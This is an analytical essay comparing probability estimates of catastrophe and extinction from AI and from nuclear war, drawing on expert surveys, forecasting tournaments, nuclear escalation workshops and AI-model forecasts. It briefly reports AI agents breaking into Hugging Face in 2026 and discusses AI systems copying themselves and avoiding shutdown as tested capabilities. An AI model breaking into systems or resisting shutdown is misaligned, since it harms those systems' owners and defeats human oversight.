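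It is harder to decide how much weight to give specialists in AI safety. They know the arguments best, but many entered the field because they were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea on which Carlsmith's argument depends. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek the arguments out. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. The sample was also small, and most of its safety researchers came from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

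Grace and colleagues also report that people who had thought more about AI's effects gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, but the size of the difference is unclear. In one appendix table, 71% of those who had thought more gave a probability above 10%, so their median would be above 10%. In another table, their median is 5%, the same as everyone else's.

### Fifty years of asking

In a poll that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973, about half of the British and American computer scientists who answered considered the risk of an eventual takeover by machines "negligible", according to Müller and Bostrom. Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

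More recent surveys repeated the same question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, so their results can be compared directly. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 2% for 2019.

This stability is surprising because researchers' expectations about the technology changed. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the year by which they gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. That left less time to make AI safe, which is a reason for more worry. Yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the mean on the broad extinction question barely moved, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Respondents may have thought that the danger depends little on the date,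 or they may have given a familiar small number without working it out.

Grace and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Neither this question nor the 2023 statement addressed which disaster was more likely.

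*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026) still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Field's survey is newer, but its respondents rated their agreement with statements, and those ratings cannot be converted into a p(doom). The figures usually cited for AI researchers' beliefs therefore predate the break-ins of 2026 and most of the progress in AI agents.

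### Surveys about nuclear war

Nuclear specialists have answered fewer and smaller surveys than AI researchers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to forecast world politics over the following decades. After 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Only the 1997 group, which included 11 experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

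| Period from 1997 | Experts' mean | Equivalent annual rate | Non-experts' mean | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The experts' average estimates fit a constant risk of about 0.5% a year. The non-experts gave much higher estimates for the shortest period but raised them too little for longer periods, unless they expected the annual risk to fall.

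Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, call the 29% a median, but Tetlock's table gives it as a mean. With 11 people and a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, the two could differ a lot. The answer scale was also crude. People could choose only multiples of 10%, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought an event closer to impossible than to 10%. The experts' 5% for ten years probably means that about half of them chose 0 and the rest 10%.

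People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile counted more occasions when the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear, and they gave higher probabilities of nuclear use in every period. A panel's answer may therefore depend on how many of its members agree with Chatham House about near misses and how many agree with Tertrais.

In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists in national security and the spread of nuclear weapons. Their median probability of a nuclear attack was 10% within five years and 20% within ten, according to Williams and colleagues. The ten-year figure equals 2.2% a year, more than four times the rate implied by the experts' ten-year forecast in 1997.

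In 2015, the Project for Study of the 21st Century polled 50 national security experts on the chance of a nuclear war that would kill more people than the Second World War did (roughly 80 million). Williams and colleagues give the median as 5% over 25 years in their text, but as 6.8% by 2030 in a table. These cannot both be the median answer to one question, though one may be the mean. The periods also differ, since 25 years from 2015 ends in 2040. The annual probability is between about 0.2% and 0.5%, depending on which figure and period are correct.

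PS21's 5% refers to a much smaller disaster than the AI researchers' 5%. Eighty million deaths is about 1% of humanity, a tenth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. None of these three nuclear surveys included a question about extinction.

American officials made their own estimates of the likelihood of war during the Cold War. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), an unofficial compilation signed only "ajj", gives median annual estimates from 1970 of 0.5% for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 1% for the Office of Civil Defense. Both means were twice as high, so a few people with high estimates pulled up the average here too. The compilation also lists a RAND estimate of 10% a year from 1953 and a Federal Emergency Management Agency estimate of 0.1% or less from 1983, the year of Petrov's false alarm. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that official opinion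 varied about a hundredfold within 30 years.

### Which forecasts can be scored

The attack in the Lugar survey did not happen. A decade without an attack had an 80% chance if the true probability of one was 20%, and a 98% chance if it was 2%. The outcome therefore favours the lower number by only 1.2 to one, which is too little to fairly call the specialists wrong. Testing their accuracy would require many forecasts of different events.

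In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock asked how likely each of 20 countries, and any terrorist or other non-state group, was to declare itself a nuclear power after a verifiable test explosion. Over the following 25 years, India, Pakistan and North Korea did so.

Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 - 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

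| Forecast of nuclear proliferation over 25 years | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 |
| The true overall rate, 12%, for every case | 0.10 |
| No change anywhere | 0.12 |

The experts were more accurate than the non-experts. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the cases that came true and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. They also beat the forecast that used the true overall rate, which nobody could have known in advance. When the experts gave a probability above 50%, it was a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

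This is evidence that specialists can predict some developments 25 years ahead, but Tetlock chose slow-moving ones, the experts were few, and only three countries account for all the successes. On another set of questions, about secession and border changes, specialists did no better than other people.

The result also provides little evidence about nuclear war. In Tetlock's sample, people who expected more proliferation were no more likely to expect nuclear use. The experts scored better than the non-experts on nuclear use after 10 and 25 years, but only because they had given lower probabilities and no nuclear attack occurred. A single attack would have reversed the ranking. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group had been more accurate would not help anyone choose between those forecasts.

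AI researchers' forecasts of extinction have no comparable test, but their forecasts of AI progress will have one. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, or download a language model and train it further without help. Accurate forecasts of this kind would show that researchers understand where the technology is going, but not that they can predict whether AI systems will seek power or whether governments will stop them in time.

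## Forecasting tournaments and panels that cover both dangers

Surveys rarely ask people to defend their opinions. In a forecasting tournament, participants write out their reasons, argue with people who disagree and can win money for accuracy. The largest tournament on existential risk asked the same people about both AI and nuclear weapons, with the same deadlines and thresholds of harm, while the big surveys of AI researchers and nuclear specialists each covered only one of these risks.

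### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, other dangers or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they forecast individually, discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. The institute offered prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately.

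For both dangers, the questions defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The AI medians below come from a write-up by Rose Hadshar and the institute.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

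The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 1.9 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was 5.1 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was more likely to cause either one, by a factor of 1.5 for catastrophe and 5.5 for extinction.

The superforecasters' estimates allow a fairer comparison of AI and nuclear risk, because the same 88 people answered all four questions. The expert estimates come from about 30 AI specialists on AI and 13 nuclear specialists on nuclear weapons, so a factor as small as 1.5 could simply reflect a difference between the two groups. The 45 experts from other fields also gave 8% for a nuclear catastrophe, which suggests that the small size of the nuclear group did not distort that figure much.

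The superforecasters' ranking reverses because they expected AI catastrophes to be deadlier. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures implies that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, but only one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The experts' figures imply one in four for AI and one in 15 for nuclear. These ratios are rough because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

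Even one in 54 looks high for nuclear war, given that the climate scientist Luke Oman guessed that the sootiest war would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. If the superforecasters had used his upper guess, their figure for nuclear extinction would have been 0.0004%, and their figure for AI extinction would have been nearly 1,000 times as high instead of five times. They may have had good reasons to be less confident than Oman. They may also have struggled, as most people do, to choose between numbers as small as 0.01% and 0.0001%, in which case their AI extinction figure could be too high as well.

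According to the Forecasting Research Institute, doubts about nuclear winter caused much of the disagreement over nuclear weapons, and the choice of base rate added to it. Many participants put the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs of 1945 killed far fewer than 10% of humanity, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some who started from zero applied a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* years without an event, the annual rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, or 3.9% for 77 years. This is an upper limit, so participants who used it still had to decide how far below it to set their estimates.

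### When the forecasters expected the danger

Participants also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050. Converting the medians for catastrophe into average annual rates gives a rough timetable:

| Period | Superforecasters, AI | Superforecasters, nuclear | Experts, AI | Experts, nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.24% | 0.12% |
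| 2050 to 2100 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

The nuclear rates change fairly little, as expected for a state risk. The superforecasters' rate for AI rises about thirtyfold after 2030 and then falls slightly, which fits a transition risk. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.35%, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure for a nuclear catastrophe. The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, and the superforecasters put it at one in a million. Neither group's median forecast was close to the risk Jacob Coxon later warned of for the end of the decade.

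The forecasts depended partly on whether AI as capable as people would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world just as profoundly. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The new question did not require AI to be the cause, so the comparison is slightly loose. It still suggests that the groups would have disagreed even if both had been certain such AI was coming, since the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'.

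Participants also divided imaginary budgets between risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second when they had to allocate $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of the risks. Hadshar explains the difference by saying that they thought current spending on AI risk was too low.

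### Scoring forecasts that nobody can wait for

Forecasting tournaments normally pay people according to how well their forecasts match what happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works badly for existential risk because the feedback comes too slowly. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for the questions about 2050 and 2100. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to the answers those groups gave.

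Suppose the median estimate for some danger is 2% among superforecasters and 10% among experts. Someone who predicted medians of 3% and 9% scores better than someone who predicted 10% and 30%, whatever either of them believes about the danger. The method relies on people expecting one another to think carefully, because then the best way to predict the others' answers is to work through the evidence. But if a whole group makes the same mistake, the people who predict that mistake score better.

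In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores were less worried about AI:

| Median by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Reciprocal scores track accuracy over short periods, but nobody has been able to test whether they do so over decades, so this isn't a strong argument for the lower numbers. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so the scores may partly measure how well they know each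 other's views.

### Four months of argument

Hardly any participants changed their minds during the tournament, even the most active ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since a forecast for 2100 is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

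Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more ordinary explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and had forgotten most of the details by the time replies arrived, often more than a week later. Another doubted that written comment threads could settle such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls.

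The groups also differed before the discussion began. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter calculated that about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, a pattern that knowledge of AI alone does not easily explain.

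### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive version. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the worried participants. For eight weeks the two sides read, wrote and talked by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

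The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it would generally exclude a future in which billions of people lived permanently under AI rule.

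The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

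The organisers then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. In their example of a good crux, a worried participant starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The estimate drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 25%, as consistency requires.

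One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of this kind because they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants' strongest cruxes were more often about progress in alignment research, so evidence that would change one side's forecasts would often have little effect on the other's.

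Both groups were confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40% chance.

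Much of the disagreement between 20% and 0.12% is therefore about timing. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while their opponents started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Many sceptics considered even their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk was a high risk.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

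Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
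|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. By Bayes' rule, each result favours the experts' view of AI progress by the same factor. Together the four results would favour it by about 65 to one if they were independent, but they are much weaker evidence than that because they share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models.

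On climate technology, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were also further off. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups beat educated members of the public by a wide margin, but did not beat a formula that continued existing trends.

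The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of any of the long-term risks. The AI results are still a fair reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, since the superforecasters were less worried partly because they expected slow progress. But they also doubted that AI could kill nearly everyone, and an AI winning a medal in mathematics has no bearing on that doubt.

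### A larger panel on nuclear war

Only 13 nuclear experts took part in the tournament. For a study published in 2024, Williams and colleagues recruited 110 experts and 41 superforecasters and asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, or about 0.25% a year, and 1% among the superforecasters, or 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public gave 10%. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on two surveys, but few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

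Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe, so this event should be more likely than the one in the tournament. The 2024 experts did give it a higher probability than the 3.4% that the tournament's nuclear experts had given for a global catastrophe by 2050. But the 2024 superforecasters gave it only 1%, while the tournament's superforecasters had given the much larger disaster 1.83% by 2050, or roughly 1.5% by 2045. The panels had different members and met two years apart, so individual forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent. Still, the mismatch suggests that a median of 1% or 2% for nuclear war could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

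Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change the risk. The experts gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk, from 5% to 10%. Multiplying 25% by 10% gives 2.5 percentage points, so scenarios with an invasion account for about half of the experts' total risk. They thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk but gave it only a 5% chance of happening. They expected six proposed policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states, to halve the risk if governments adopted all of them.

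### Should Londoners have left in March 2022?

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, estimated the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear attack within a month. They concluded that the risk was too low to justify leaving. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, published a reply with his own numbers.

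| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO use nuclear weapons on each other within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London is hit | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed resident has not got out in time | 25% | 70% |
| The resident dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's estimate is 15 times higher than Samotsvety's. Most of the difference comes from what would happen after a nuclear war started, since his figure for the chance of such a war is only 1.5 times theirs. Samotsvety gave London an 18% chance of being hit if a nuclear war started, which implied that leaders could probably stop it from spreading. Strategists have argued about that since the start of the Cold War, and Scoblic thought the evidence was far too thin for such confidence. He also criticised Samotsvety's first step for having no history to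 draw on. He preferred to multiply the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year (5%) by the chance that such a war would turn nuclear (25%).

Scoblic's deeper objection was that nuclear war comes close to Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which there are no statistics of past cases from which to calculate a probability. Samotsvety answered that total ignorance about four outcomes, ranging from a single accident to attacks on cities such as London, would mean giving each 25%, not giving London 50%. Scoblic replied that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Forecasters can make the chance of escalation as small as they like by splitting containment into separate outcomes, such as containment on one battlefield, in one region or in one country. He is right, though his own estimate of 65% has no firmer basis.

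The forecasters also argued that their readers would leave London at the first serious warning, which accounts for a factor of about three. After that adjustment, Scoblic's estimate fell within the range of the team's eight individual forecasts, which ran from 0.02% down to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million. The team's forecasts differed from one another far more than their average differed from Scoblic's estimate.

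### Twenty orders of magnitude

In a footnote to his critique, Scoblic quoted James Acton, a physicist and nuclear specialist who believed in forecasting but felt unable to estimate even the order of magnitude of the probability of nuclear use. Acton later tested how much other people's estimates differed. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe three workshops they held in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The 36 participants included forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on particular countries. Scoblic took part, as did Bruno Tertrais, who had found that no past incident came very close to nuclear war.

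Each workshop dealt with four imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and one opponent: North Korea, Russia or China. Every crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving up a ladder of five further steps:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The opponent puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The opponent uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
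5. The opponent attacks an American state with nuclear weapons.

For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened every second, one participant's figures implied that such a war would occur after about 11 seconds, while another's implied that it would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

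Long chains exaggerate differences of this kind. If one person gives each of the five steps a 10% chance and another gives each 1%, their results are one in 100,000 and one in ten billion, so a tenfold difference on each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result. Kwong and colleagues also accept that the very smallest estimates all mean roughly that the person thinks such a war is practically impossible. But they consider the difference between one in 100,000 and one in ten billion a real disagreement.

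Unlike in the tournament, the specialists were no more pessimistic than the forecasters. About two-thirds of the answers to the question that had divided Samotsvety and Scoblic were optimistic, rating a war as more likely to stop after the first nuclear use than to continue to each higher step. Participants were also surprisingly sure how an all-out war would come about. On average, they gave the escalation route they thought most likely a probability of 70 to 75%, although between them they chose at least five different routes for every crisis.

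Kwong and colleagues argue that nuclear war is still worth forecasting because experts would disagree just as much without numbers, and leaders who never saw the numbers would not notice the disagreement. That is a good reason to ask for estimates, but not to trust their average. The medians of the larger panels also don't show how much their members disagree, since a panel of 100 people has a median whether its estimates differ by a factor of three or a million.

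Some workshop participants had never encountered conditional probabilities. Each workshop also dealt with a different opponent, so nobody can tell whether the results differed because of the countries or the participants.

### The 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, conducted from May 19 to June 10, 2026, produced the most recent forecasts of AI catastrophe by a panel of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. Participants considered two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

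| Experts' median chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress thus multiplies the risk by about 12 in the short term and by five over the century. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing in between were possible, the risk by 2100 would be 6%. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into acting before a larger one killed hundreds of millions.

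The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, including nuclear war. With rapid AI progress, they put it at 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the danger to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. For these experts, whether AI is a bigger threat than all other causes combined depends on how fast it improves in the next few years. AI's share may overlap with those of other causes, because some participants thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe. For example, a nuclear war that began with a mistake by an AI system could count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one.

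In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. In 2026, after four years of startling progress, experts gave 10%, even assuming that progress would be rapid. The comparison shows how much a headline figure depends on who is on the panel. It doesn't show that anyone became less worried, because the two panels were made up of different people and the 2022 group drew heavily on effective altruists.

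The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about some harms from AI. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Participants most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

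In the tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the benefits of AI, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* contains no new estimates of catastrophe. The experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe therefore date from before the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

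## Forecasts made by AI models

Human panels take weeks to organise, and their forecasts soon go out of date. AI models can answer the same questions every week. On short-range questions, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters. In the autumn of 2026, two projects used AI models to estimate the danger from AI.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On September 11, 2026, the organisation behind the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel launched a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and its project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), describe the method:

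1. The institute takes the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. It allows only one model from each family.
2. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the pages it finds and submits its probabilities with a short justification and its main sources.
3. The institute publishes the four forecasts and their median, and repeats the process every week.

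The threshold for a catastrophe is again the death of 10% of humanity, and it counts as an AI catastrophe if AI is the most direct cause. These are the medians from September 10:

| Deadline | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' median forecast of 6% for 2050 is three times what the experts on the human panel had given a few months earlier. The individual forecasts ran from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). For the median to be 6%, the other two, from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, must average 6%, which puts both between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was well below them. All four models came from just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

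The AI models' forecasts look like a transition risk, with an annual rate that rises and then falls. The rate is 0.01% in the first year, then averages about 0.14% until the end of 2030, 0.29% until 2050 and 0.14% for the rest of the century.

The institute also asks the models how the danger depends on AI progress. Their median forecast for the highest score on the capabilities index on March 10, 2027 was 176. The institute then had each model assume a higher score, one that the model had given a one in four chance of being exceeded. On that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

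There are two reasons to be careful with that factor. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast would not show that faster progress causes the extra danger. A high score in March might also be a sign that companies were racing one another and skipping safety tests, which would be dangerous in itself.

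### What the dashboard implies about nuclear war

The institute's list of AIRO topics covers catastrophes in general, AI catastrophes, biological and cyber risks, and other harms from AI. Nuclear war has no forecast of its own, but the table gives a rough upper limit. Subtracting the AI column from the any-cause column leaves about 0.6% by 2030, 2.5% by 2050 and 6.7% by 2100. Nuclear war has to share that remainder with pandemics and everything else. (A nuclear war that AI caused would count as an AI catastrophe, and subtracting medians is only approximate.)

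The models' forecasts therefore make AI at least 2.4 times as likely as nuclear war to cause a global catastrophe by 2050. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had ranked nuclear war above AI. The table doesn't show which is more likely to cause one by 2030, because the remainder is slightly larger than the AI figure.

The remainder also rises sixfold after the first year, from about 0.03% for the first 12 months to 0.18% a year until the end of 2030, although a state risk such as nuclear war should change little from one year to the next. Part of the reason may be that a famine takes time to kill people, so deaths from a war late in the first year might not reach the threshold before the deadline. The models may also have adjusted their answers badly from one deadline to another.

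### One question for 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 models from 33 developers the broad question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question set no deadline, and the models had no web access. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered and averaged the answers, at a total cost of about $35.

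The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the middle 90% of the researchers. Averaging five runs makes the models look more alike than they are, because the same model gives different answers on different runs. But judging by Kauk's reliability figures, answers from single runs would still have varied only about a quarter as much as the researchers' did.

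More expensive models gave higher estimates. After adjusting for other differences, such as release date, the estimate for a typical model rose from 7% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end. Price is a rough guide to ability, so the pattern may arise because more capable models understand the danger better, or because they have absorbed more of what worried people have written about it. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change, which could help separate these explanations.

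Newer models gave risk estimates that were closer to one another than those of older models, but no higher. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its best estimate but raised the upper end of its plausible range. When they had to choose among four causes, the models picked loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never picked deliberate misuse.

### Why 10% and 6% do not conflict

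AIRO's 6% for 2050 and Kauk's 10% refer to different events. AIRO's forecast includes a disaster in which AI kills a billion people and the rest recover, which Kauk's excludes. Kauk's also covers AI taking permanent control without killing many people. AIRO leaves that outcome out of its main forecast but asks about disempowerment separately. Kauk's question has no deadline, so it includes disasters in the next century and later.

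One forecaster could give both numbers. In an invented breakdown, theforecaster sees a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and expects a third of such catastrophes to end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, which contributes 2 percentage points to the answer to Kauk's question. A takeover by 2050 with few deaths adds 3 points, and extinction or disempowerment after 2050 adds 5, for a total of 10%.

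AIRO's models also had access to the latest news, including reports on the summer's break-ins, while Kauk's had only their training to draw on. AIRO uses only four of the most capable models, while Kauk included cheap ones and some more than two years old.

### The accuracy record

The best evidence in favour of AI forecasters comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms where people have already given a probability. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model.

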